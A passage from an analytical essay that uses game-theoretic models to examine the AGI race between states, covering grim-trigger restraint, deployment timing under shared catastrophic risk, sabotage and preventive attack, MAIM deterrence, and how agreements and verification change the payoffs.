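2. If AGI does not arrive, both countries accelerate from then on. Each will bear the shared cost of 1. Each also loses *C* − *D* = 0.5 in every later round without AGI, and there are 1.5 such rounds on average. The loss is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.
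3. The punishment happens only if the game continues, so its expected cost is 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05. Cheating loses 0.35 overall.

The same calculation at other values of *p* gives these long-run payoffs:

| *p* | Both hold back | Accelerate alone, and the rival never responds | Accelerate, and the rival responds in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.67 | 8 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 9.25 | 7.15 |
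| 0.75 | 9 | 11.5 | 7.75 |

Restraint is stable when *p* exceeds 0.5. This would hold even if the interim returns were all zero, because the condition would then be *p* > 1 − *c*/*g*, which is also 0.5 in this example. The shared cost deters a country from setting off permanent acceleration, because that country would probably have to bear it.

The threat works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration before AGI arrives. A round has no fixed length in the model, but the natural reading is the time it takes to notice and respond. Suppose AGI is three years away on average and interim returns are zero. If noticing and responding takes six months, AGI is six rounds away, *p* is about 0.83 and restraint holds. If it takes two years, AGI is one and a half rounds away, *p* is about 0.33 and restraint fails. Faster detection therefore has much the same effect as a later arrival date.

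A grim trigger also ends cooperation for good after one false alarm, even though both countries would then gain by starting again. If each expects the other to agree to a fresh start, the threat of permanent acceleration is no longer credible. Abraham and colleagues' model also makes restraint easier to sustain by assuming that a round of cheating leaves no lasting lead, whereas real capabilities accumulate. In the model, if AGI does not arrive in that round and both countries accelerate in the next, they have even odds again.

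### An arrival chance that changes over time

If *p* is constant, the countries learn nothing from ten rounds without AGI and still expect to wait as long as they did at the start. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a growing stock of knowledge could make arrival more likely with each round. Roussel and colleagues also leave this extension of their one-shot game to later work.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat any repeated game as a finite series of rounds followed by an end-game. Players can cooperate in the early rounds if they can threaten each other seriously enough in the end-game, which requires the end-game to have more than one equilibrium. They can then agree to play the good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and the bad one if anyone has cheated.

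A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium and a stag hunt has two, so the difference between them matters more as AGI's arrival approaches. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first round. If it has not yet arrived, the chance rises to 20, 40, 70 and 100 percent in the following rounds. The interim returns are the same as in the grim trigger example.

- At *c* = 1, both countries accelerate in the fifth round whatever has happened before. Nothing done in the fourth round can change that, so they accelerate then too, and so on back to the first round, when AGI was only 10 percent likely to arrive.
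- At *c* = 3, mutual restraint is worth 6 in the fifth round and mutual acceleration is worth 3, and both are equilibria. In the first round, a country could gain 0.35 by accelerating, but the threatened punishment has an expected cost of about 3.3. Restraint holds in all five rounds.

Cooperation can unravel even if the arrival chance never reaches 100 percent. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, mutual cooperation pays each player 2 per round, and the chance of another round gradually falls toward one half. Near one half, lasting cooperation is worth about 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ..., or 4 in total. If a player can gain 5 by cheating, cooperation fails near the end and therefore fails from the beginning, however slowly the chance of another round declines. If cheating gains only 4, cooperation can survive when the decline is slow enough. To predict a race, an analyst therefore needs both a forecast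 of how AGI's likelihood changes each year and a comparison of the gain from cheating with the value of the cooperation that remains.

The payoffs may change before the final round. In the five-round example, suppose the shared cost is 1 if AGI arrives in the first three rounds and 3 if it arrives later, perhaps because later systems would be more powerful. The last two rounds are then stag hunts, and the threat of mutual acceleration in them is enough to sustain restraint from the start. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) studies a related case, in which cooperation itself makes defection less and less attractive. If defection eventually stops being advantageous, players may be able to cooperate from the first round. This might happen between two governments that built up joint safety work over several years, although they would have to begin while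 cheating was still advantageous.

Cooperation also depends on who knows the date. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies two partners who each know privately when they will leave. The partnership ends when either leaves. If their leaving dates are unrelated, they can cooperate until the last round under the same condition as partners who know nothing about the dates. A partner with two rounds left keeps working because the other probably expects to stay longer and will stop working if the first does. If both know both dates, backward induction rules out cooperation altogether. When the dates are strongly related, a simple trigger strategy fails, but Salmi constructs a more complicated, partly random one that still sustains cooperation for most of a long partnership.

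In a prisoner's dilemma, then, a public and precise forecast of AGI's arrival could do more damage than vague private ones. The comparison with Salmi's partnership is imperfect, because the partnership's last round is no more valuable than the others. A government that privately knew its own program was about to succeed would have much more to gain by cheating at the end.

The two-speed matrix may exaggerate the unraveling. *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) considers games in which the chance of another round falls to zero over time. When players choose from a continuous range, such as a level of safety, some cooperation can survive if that chance falls slowly enough. Very small concessions create little temptation to cheat, so even a small chance of future cooperation can sustain them. Two governments that could no longer maintain full restraint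 might still maintain a little extra testing.

### Deploying early despite shared ruin

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan studies the end of the race, when two states could each deploy AGI and must decide how long to wait. Waiting makes AGI safer. The chance that it is safe is *π* = 1 − exp(−*λt*), where *t* is the time spent on safety research and *λ* is the speed of learning. The state that deploys, the leader, pays a cost *I*. If AGI is safe, the leader receives most of its value *V* and the follower gets a share *s*. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss *R*. (The symbols *R* and *s* replace two of Tan's.) The expected payoffs are:

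- Leader: (1 − *s*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*R* − *I*
- Follower: *sπV* − (1 − *π*)*R*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*R*, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*. If the winner takes everything, so that *s* is zero, a state prefers leading when *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*R*]/*π*. The suicide region, in which a state deploys at an expected loss, lies between those two values.

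Suppose *V* is 10, *I* is 2 and *R* is 50. When AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, the suicide region runs from *V* = 2.5 to *V* = 15. The leader expects a payoff of 8 − 10 − 2 = −4 and the follower expects −10, so each state would rather lead.

The same numbers correspond to dates if *V* stays constant and *λ* is 0.2 a year. Leading becomes better than following once AGI is 20 percent likely to be safe, which takes about 13 months. A state with no rival would break even only once AGI was 87 percent likely to be safe, after about ten years. Doubling *R* to 100 would move the later date to about 13 years and leave the earlier one unchanged. In Tan's model, a greater danger therefore widens the suicide region without delaying deployment.

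The incentive to deploy is stronger if each state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then also appears to reduce the expected loss from ruin, by *R* times the perceived difference in safety. If *R* is 50 and the perceived difference is 10 percentage points, this adds 5 to the perceived benefit of deploying, which is more than the cost *I*. Because this benefit grows with *R*, the states most afraid of catastrophe may be the quickest to deploy.

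The argument depends heavily on what happens if a state waits. The follower's payoff assumes that the rival has already deployed. Tan makes this assumption openly, describing a race already under way in which the rival's acceleration is the default. In Abraham and colleagues' matrix, too, the shared cost no longer affects the choice once the rival accelerates. But the rival might wait. Suppose that if a state waits, its rival deploys first with probability *h*, and that the payoff is 0 if both keep waiting. With *V* = 10, *R* = 50 and AGI 80 percent likely to be safe, deploying yields −4 and waiting yields −10*h*, so deploying is better only if *h* exceeds 40 percent. If *R* is 100, the payoffs are −14 and −20*h*, and *h* must exceed 70 percent, so the danger does deter a state that is unsure whether its rival will deploy.

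Tan predicts a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes the danger obvious, would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This follows if each state is certain the other is about to deploy. If the states are uncertain, a warning shot could help by raising *R*, as long as it did not also convince each state that its rival was the reckless one.

Two changes to the payoffs would close the suicide region. A government or treaty body could make the leader post a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. In the illustration, the deposit would have to be 100, twice each state's loss, to delay deployment until it benefited the two states together. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin. The states could also agree to share the prize, but the follower would have to receive about 45 percent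 for the same effect, which is close to giving up the contest.

The model is less informative about when deployment would happen than its mathematics suggests. Tan lets the value of AGI grow randomly, as in financial models of when to exercise an option, but derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment, which leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. The ten years in the example is therefore only a break-even date, and a lone state would probably wait longer.

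### Research that creates a common hazard

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, up to a maximum speed. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and there is no finish line or single prize.

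The two central patterns of behavior are *racing*, in which both firms always develop at full speed, and *pacing*, in which firms that are level with each other and with safety advance only as fast as safety does, so they run no risk.

An example shows when each pattern is stable, using yearly rates in the same proportions as one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances at half the full speed of development, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. When development is ahead of safety, the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead it is.

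- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, pacing is unstable. Racing makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year and pacing by only 5 percent, so the extra growth outweighs the risk.
- If the risk is between 5 and 10 percent, both patterns are equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, as in a stag hunt.
- If the risk is above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader would slow down even against a rival that never does, because this would cost it 10 percentage points of growth and remove a larger risk.

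Below 5 percent, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing harms outsiders, since a disaster hurts the firms in this model only by ending their profits. If the firms also counted some of the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

A greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but has no effect on when states deploy in Tan's game. Tan's follower cannot reduce the danger once the leader has deployed. Fudenberg and Koh's leader can reduce it at any time by slowing down, and a rival that shares the risk may have reason to slow down too. An analyst can choose between the models by asking whether the danger comes from one irreversible deployment or builds up as research advances.

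Pacing can also come too late. Capabilities that are already ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. In the example, if the risk is 6 percent a year, two level firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about four and a half months, and will otherwise race on. At 9 percent, they will wait up to 15 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the risk comes only from advancing the technology, so a pause ends it immediately. Whether a late pause is worthwhile therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from existing systems or from building new ones.

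When firms see each other's capabilities immediately, a firm that speeds up gains almost nothing before its rival responds, so a grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer it to racing and the risk is not above the upper limit. In practice, companies develop models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a new model is invisible to the rival and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and keep its lead after its rival finds out. Cheating in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game leaves no such lead.

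With the yearly rates above, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is:

| Yearly risk of disaster when racing | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The lag matters most when the danger is only slightly greater than the benefit of racing. If the danger is 6 percent, keeping new models hidden for a year would make pacing unstable. At 10 percent, secrecy alone would not make it unstable, although joint racing is also an equilibrium with any lag.

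## Adding sabotage, preventive attack and deterrence

In the models so far, a country can improve its chance of arriving first only by changing its own program. It could also damage its rival's program, through anything from a covert cyberattack to missile strikes on data centers. In the running example, suppose both countries stay on baseline, so neither incurs the shared cost *c*, but either may sabotage the other. A country that does so alone raises its chance of arriving first from 50 to 75 percent. Apart from its effect on the odds, the operation lowers the saboteur's payoff by 0.5 points and the victim's by 1.

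| | Country 2 refrains | Country 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 refrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7.5 |
| **Country 1 sabotages** | 7.5, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 |

Sabotage is the dominant strategy, so both countries end with 4.5 when they could have had 6. Root's sabotage game has the same structure, with economic growth highest if both countries cooperate. Root then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry fiercer and less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last model, which includes cumulative dangers to both countries from misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend). The two countries may then have reason to work together to keep the technology from spreading.

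The example, whose numbers are not Root's, shows why wonder weapons strengthen the incentive to sabotage and shared dangers weaken it. Against a rival that refrains, sabotage raises a country's expected prize by 2 points and uses up 0.5, a net gain of 1.5. If wonder weapons doubled the gap between first and second place from 8 to 16, the net gain would be 3.5. Mutual restraint would then be stable only if sabotage created a danger that lowered each country's payoff by more than 3.5 points, instead of 1.5.

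Root's result for repeated play is less expected, because in other repeated games the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint. That threat works only if the victim can still punish. If one successful attack puts the rival too far behind to respond, more rounds mainly add chances to strike.

Unlike acceleration, sabotage can also delay AGI. At *c* = 3, each country gets 3 if both accelerate, but 4.5 if both sabotage at normal speed. A government that fears the technology more than coming second might therefore regard sabotage as a safety measure.

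### When a preventive attack appears worthwhile

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, distinguishes it in the Perry World House collection from a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it expects the adversary to strike first. A government deciding on a preventive attack can use a simple test. It should consider attacking only if

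belief in an imminent breakthrough × chance of success × loss averted > cost of attacking.

The belief is the probability the government assigns to its rival being about to succeed. The cost includes retaliation and any wider war. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would mean a loss of 100 for the government, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing it and a cost of 20. The threshold belief is then 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 40 percent. If the cost is 60, the threshold is 120 percent, so an attack would not be justified even if the government were certain that its rival was about to succeed.

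| Case | Loss averted | Chance of success | Cost | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 50% | 20 | 40% |
| Severe retaliation | 100 | 50% | 60 | None |
| Attack only delays the rival | 30 | 50% | 20 | None |
| Cheap covert operation | 100 | 5% | 1 | 20% |

The last case shows that defending a target may not be enough to deter an attack. An operation that fails 19 times in 20 is still tempting if it costs almost nothing, and Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI targets need very little investment.

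RAND's main study of the problem uses similar variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists them as the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A government that expects to fight anyway counts only the additional harm of fighting now as a cost. If, in the second case, it would eventually bear 45 of the 60 points anyway, the net cost falls to 15 and the threshold to 30 percent.

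The study considers three scenarios. The working-paper version, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concludes that war is unlikely, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

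One possible reason follows from the formula. A laggard facing a stronger rival might have a 30 percent chance of success at a cost of 40, so no belief would be high enough to justify an attack. A country that already had AGI might have an 80 percent chance at a cost of 10, so a belief of 12.5 percent would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but a leader may be more dangerous than a laggard because its attack is more likely to succeed and has a lower cost, even though the laggard has more to fear.

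### Acting on a false alarm

Governments would have to form their beliefs from incomplete intelligence. Suppose that a rival has a 10 percent chance of being close to a breakthrough. An intelligence agency raises the alarm in 80 percent of cases in which the breakthrough is real, and in 10 percent of cases in which it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations:

1. In 100, the rival is close to a breakthrough, and the agency raises the alarm in 80.
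2. In 900, the rival is not close, and the agency raises the alarm in 90.
3. The agency therefore raises 170 alarms, of which 80, or 47 percent, are correct.

An alarm raises the government's belief that there is a breakthrough from 10 to 47 percent, which is above the 40 percent threshold, so the government attacks. Attacking is rational even though it is more likely than not that there is no breakthrough, because the expected benefit of 0.47 × 0.5 × 100, or 23.5, exceeds the 20 the government loses by attacking.

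Better intelligence does not always make an attack less likely. With the same prior belief and detection rate, different rates of false alarm have these results:

| False alarm rate | Belief after an alarm | Decision | Overall chance of a mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | Wait | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | Attack | 9% |
| 5% | 64% | Attack | 4.5% |
| 1% | 90% | Attack | 0.9% |

No one acts on warnings from an agency that raises too many false alarms. As the agency becomes more accurate, the government starts to trust it and may attack because of a false alarm. Such attacks become rare only once the agency improves further. An analyst who proposes better monitoring therefore needs to know whether it would be accurate enough to make them rare.

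AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a plausible false alarm in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a surge toward superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts can also miss real progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its efficiency came from algorithms, which are harder to observe than data centers.

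The test also leaves out the option of waiting. If the government in the example could get a second, equally reliable and independent warning, it would attack only if both agreed. Its belief would then be 88 percent, and the expected net benefit of the whole plan would rise from 3.5 to 10.2. Waiting would be better unless the chance of losing the opportunity to attack was above about 65 percent. But two reports that rely on the same chip purchases are not independent, and a very rapid breakthrough might leave no time for a second warning.

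### Secret programs and preventive war

The example treats the 10 percent chance as fixed, but the rival decides whether to attempt a breakthrough, and its decision depends on whether it expects an attack. Political scientists have studied this problem with nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash cite two of the main theories.

In "Known Unknowns" (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state will not start a weapons program if its adversary can see the program and would gain by attacking it. The threat alone prevents the program, so there is no war. If the state can hide its program, the threat deters it less reliably, and the adversary, knowing this, may attack a program that does not exist. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

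In a simplified version with the same intelligence agency, if the rival never attempted a secret breakthrough, every alarm would be false and the government would ignore them all. But the rival could then safely make the attempt. If the government instead attacked after every alarm, the rival would stop trying, every alarm would again be false, and attacking would no longer make sense. So in the only equilibrium, the government can't predict whether the rival will make the attempt, and the rival can't predict whether the government will attack after an alarm.

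Suppose the rival gains 20 from a successful breakthrough and loses 40 if attacked. The rival attempts a breakthrough 7.7 percent of the time, so after an alarm the government believes there is exactly a 40 percent chance that an attempt is under way. The government attacks after 56 percent of alarms, which leaves the rival indifferent between trying and not trying. Three in five attacks hit a rival that was not attempting a breakthrough.

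Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent would not change that proportion, because the government would still attack only when its belief reached 40 percent. But secret attempts would fall to 0.8 percent, and the overall chance of a mistaken attack would fall from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Better intelligence therefore looks more useful once the rival can respond than it did in the table. Lowering the cost of an attack to 10, by contrast, would reduce the threshold to 20 percent, and four attacks in five would be mistakes.

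Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's "A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War" (2016) adds time to the analysis. One state works toward a weapon while another, which sees its progress imperfectly, keeps revising its estimate of how close the program is to success. The second state has little reason to attack while success seems distant, but more reason as it seems to get closer. The model fits AGI imperfectly because a nuclear program has a recognizable end point, and nobody is sure what the equivalent would be for AI.

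### Why leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts

Every quantity in the test is a leader's belief. Mueller argues in the Perry World House chapter that the actual rate of progress toward AGI and its consequences matter less for stability than what decision-makers expect. Whether AGI would give a country a decisive military advantage is disputed, but a leader who wrongly expects it to may still attack.

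Small differences in prior belief can determine whether a government attacks. With the intelligence agency described above, a government will attack after an alarm if it already thought the chance of a breakthrough was above 7.7 percent. A government that starts at 5 percent will raise its estimate to 30 percent after an alarm, and will wait. If speeches and company announcements have already persuaded it that the chance is 10 percent, it will attack after the same alarm.

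Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. The American government would find this advice hard to follow, since AI companies have a strong incentive to attract investment with ambitious claims. Clark sees a dilemma in RAND's findings, because explaining AGI's power to policymakers could make them more willing to attack, but leaving them ignorant is hard to defend.

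The dilemma is less severe if one separates two beliefs. The belief that AGI could escape everyone's control raises a leader's *c*, which favors restraint in the leader's own program. The belief that AGI would give its owner lasting dominance raises *A* − *B*, which favors racing. It also raises the expected loss from a rival's success, which favors attack. Warnings that AGI will be "powerful" can encourage both beliefs. But fear of an accident can also support an attack if the leader thinks the rival is the one likely to cause it.

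Chinese leaders may also not want to prevent an American breakthrough. Mueller suggests that they might prefer to let American companies go first, copy what works and use it more effectively. They would then want to spy on American laboratories, and destroying those laboratories would be against their interests. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

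### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the condition in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics.

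MAIM can be modeled as a game with three moves. The leader either holds back or bids for dominance. If it bids, the rival either accepts the bid or sabotages the project. If the rival sabotages the project, the leader either backs down or goes to war. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The leader holds back | 6 | 6 |
| The leader bids and the rival does nothing | 10 | −10 |
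| The rival sabotages the bid and the leader backs down | 4 | 4 |
| The rival sabotages the bid and the leader goes to war | −20 | −20 |

The analyst solves the game from the last move to the first:

1. After sabotage, the leader gets 4 by backing down and −20 by going to war, so it backs down.
2. The rival expects this. Sabotage gives it 4 and doing nothing gives it −10, so it would sabotage a bid.
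3. The leader expects sabotage. Bidding would give it 4 and holding back gives it 6, so it holds back.

Nobody sabotages anything in this equilibrium. The threat is enough, as long as both sides believe that sabotage would happen, would work and would not lead to war.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates how likely these beliefs are to hold. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. The estimates are one researcher's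 judgments, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result to 51 percent. Delaney also notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

#### Whether the threat is credible

In the game, sabotage remains the rival's best choice only while it sees a less than 58 percent chance that the leader, the United States, will respond with war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. American nuclear weapons might therefore deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

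Deterrence also depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. If it succeeds half the time, and the leader wins whenever it fails, bidding for dominance gives the leader an average of 7, more than the 6 it gets by holding back. The rival still prefers sabotage, because an average of −3 is better than −10. So the leader bids and the rival sabotages, which is the combination MAIM is meant to prevent. With these payoffs, the leader holds back only if sabotage succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

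Several critics doubt that sabotage would be so effective. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he made with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that developers could usually restart after an attack, so sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. In tabletop exercises he has seen, covert sabotage slowed both countries but did not stop either one.

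Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic problem, which is that a country loses its program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it. In the game, the leader would therefore get 6 after successful sabotage instead of 4. It would then lose nothing by bidding, so any chance of the sabotage failing would make a bid worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centers are hard to hide or bury, that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that states could block the fragile supply chains for advanced chips. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because threats against the riskiest methods would encourage that state to choose safer ones and protecting the project would use up resources. If protection lowered the leader's payoff in the game by 2 points, a bid that sabotage defeats half the time would yield 5 instead of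 7, and the leader would hold back. But if that protection also reduced the success rate of sabotage below one third, the bid would be worthwhile again. Their reply is therefore persuasive only while defense is expensive and not very effective.

#### Whether states could see the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear red lines, visible attacks and the ability to identify the attacker. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a leader could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack.

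Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design their own successors. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The MIRI essay argues that a much faster recursion is plausible and that a red line so close to superintelligence leaves little margin for error. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

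Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. A state could also begin with minor sabotage to show that its rival was going too far. This reasonably answers the complaint that red lines are vague, but it does not solve the problem of false alarms. An ambiguous threat can make a leader more cautious, but it does not help the rival judge whether the leader has crossed the line.

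#### Whether it would lead to war

MAD gives each side a reason to wait, because a state that can retaliate after an attack does not have to strike first. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike a routine part of the system. Each government would watch its rival's progress with near-paranoid intensity, which could create what Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

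Fear of being attacked can lead a government to attack even when its fear of the technology would not. In the original test, a belief of 20 percent is too low to justify an attack, since the expected benefit is 10 and the loss is 20. Suppose the government also fears a strike on its own program that would cause a loss of 30, and believes that attacking first would prevent it. It will then attack if it thinks the chance of such a strike is more than one third. Its rival may be making the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear an attack.

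Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if no one adopted MAIM. They argue that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that agreed steps of escalation would make it less chaotic. Such rules could help if states would attack even without MAIM. But if states mostly would not, as Burdette and Demelash's estimate of a low risk suggests, adopting a doctrine of preparing for sabotage could create the danger it was meant to manage.

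### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller's Perry World House chapter describes three ways to avert a preventive attack, and each changes a different part of the test. Protecting AI facilities lowers the attack's chance of success, threatening retaliation increases the harm the rival expects if it attacks, and reassuring the rival reduces the loss it expects if it does nothing.

An advantage of protection is that most of it threatens nobody. RAND's study, as quoted by Clark, recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would make resilience the center of American policy, whatever course the technology takes. But a country has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Threats cost less, but they are hard to make credible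 against small attacks and fail against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. The ability to identify attackers is therefore useful under almost any strategy.

Supporters of MAIM see protection differently, because the arrangement requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might want remote data centers that a rival could disable with little loss of life, while someone with the opposite preference would want hardened ones. Part of this disagreement is about timing. Attacking a program is pointless once it is secure, so a rival may see its last opportunity disappearing while the defenses are going up. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of success this year and only a 10 percent chance next year, a rival that is inclined to wait for better intelligence has a strong reason to attack now.

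Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. The proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither country could gain total dominance in a single moment. If a sudden leap is possible, the promises would be hardest to keep when they mattered most.

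A leading country could also promise not to use AGI to destroy its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such a promise is hard to believe. The country would make it while other states could still punish a breach, but would have to keep it after AGI had made the country far stronger. Its leaders, or their intentions, might also have changed by then. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it, so rivals learn little from the promise unless such a government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. Ordinary damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough loss.

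Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states cannot trust such assurances. But an assurance can prevent an attack without being fully convincing. In the original test, the rival was certain that it would lose 100 from an imminent breakthrough. Suppose it instead sees a 60 percent chance that the breakthrough would give the leader decisive power, and a 90 percent chance that the leader would use that power to crush it. The expected loss is then 54, and the threshold belief rises from 40 to 74 percent. If an assurance lowers the second probability from 90 to 60 percent, the expected loss falls to 36 and no belief is high enough to justify an attack. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust the leader only until it catches up.

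## Testing agreements and verification in the model

A promise not to abuse AGI can avert an attack if it changes a payoff or belief in the rival's calculation. Analysts can test any proposal for slowing the race by asking which payoff or belief it would change, recalculating the matrix and checking whether either country would still gain by accelerating. The hardest case for such a proposal in the running example is *c* = 1, where accelerating is dominant. A country that accelerates gets 7 rather than 6 if its rival shows restraint, and 5 rather than 3 if its rival accelerates.

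| Policy | What it changes | What would make mutual baseline stable at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | The gap between *A* and *B* | The winner hands over more than 2 points, even if it cheated |
| Penalties | The return to accelerating | An expected penalty of more than 1 point |
| Common evidence of danger | The shared cost that governments perceive | Both governments put *c* above 2 |
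| Verification | Belief in the rival's restraint, and the chance that cheating goes unanswered | Inspectors detect cheating at least half the time |

### Sharing benefits, imposing penalties and comparing evidence

Suppose the winner must give the loser *t* points of its prize. The gap between first and second place shrinks by 2*t*, so the gain from accelerating falls from 2 to 2 − 0.5*t*. That gain drops below the shared cost of 1 once *t* exceeds 2. Raising *B* alone, for instance by making AGI easier to copy, would have the same effect once *B* passed 6.

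The result depends on whether the pledge binds cheaters. If only complying countries share, a country that accelerates alone still expects 7, while complying still yields 6 because each country is as likely to give as to receive. To deter cheating, the winner therefore has to share even after breaking the agreement, when it has AGI and its rival has little means of enforcing the pledge. Mueller advises in the Perry World House collection that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behavior. If joint research were worth 1.5 points to each country before AGI arrived, and a cheater lost it immediately, complying would yield 7.5 and accelerating alone 7.

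Mutual restraint is stable only if the penalty on any country that accelerates exceeds 1 point. Between 1 and 2 points, the game is a stag hunt, since each country would still accelerate if its rival did. Above 2 points, restraint is dominant, meaning it is each country's best choice whatever its rival does. If only one violation in four is penalized, these thresholds rise to 4 and 8 points.

No authority can fine the United States or China, so the competitors would have to punish each other. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos modeled such peer incentives in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021). In their model, sanctions slow unsafe developers as intended under some conditions but suppress useful innovation under others. Rewards for safe developers largely avoid this problem. The race matrix cannot show this drawback of sanctions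 because its payoff for AGI is the same whenever AGI arrives.

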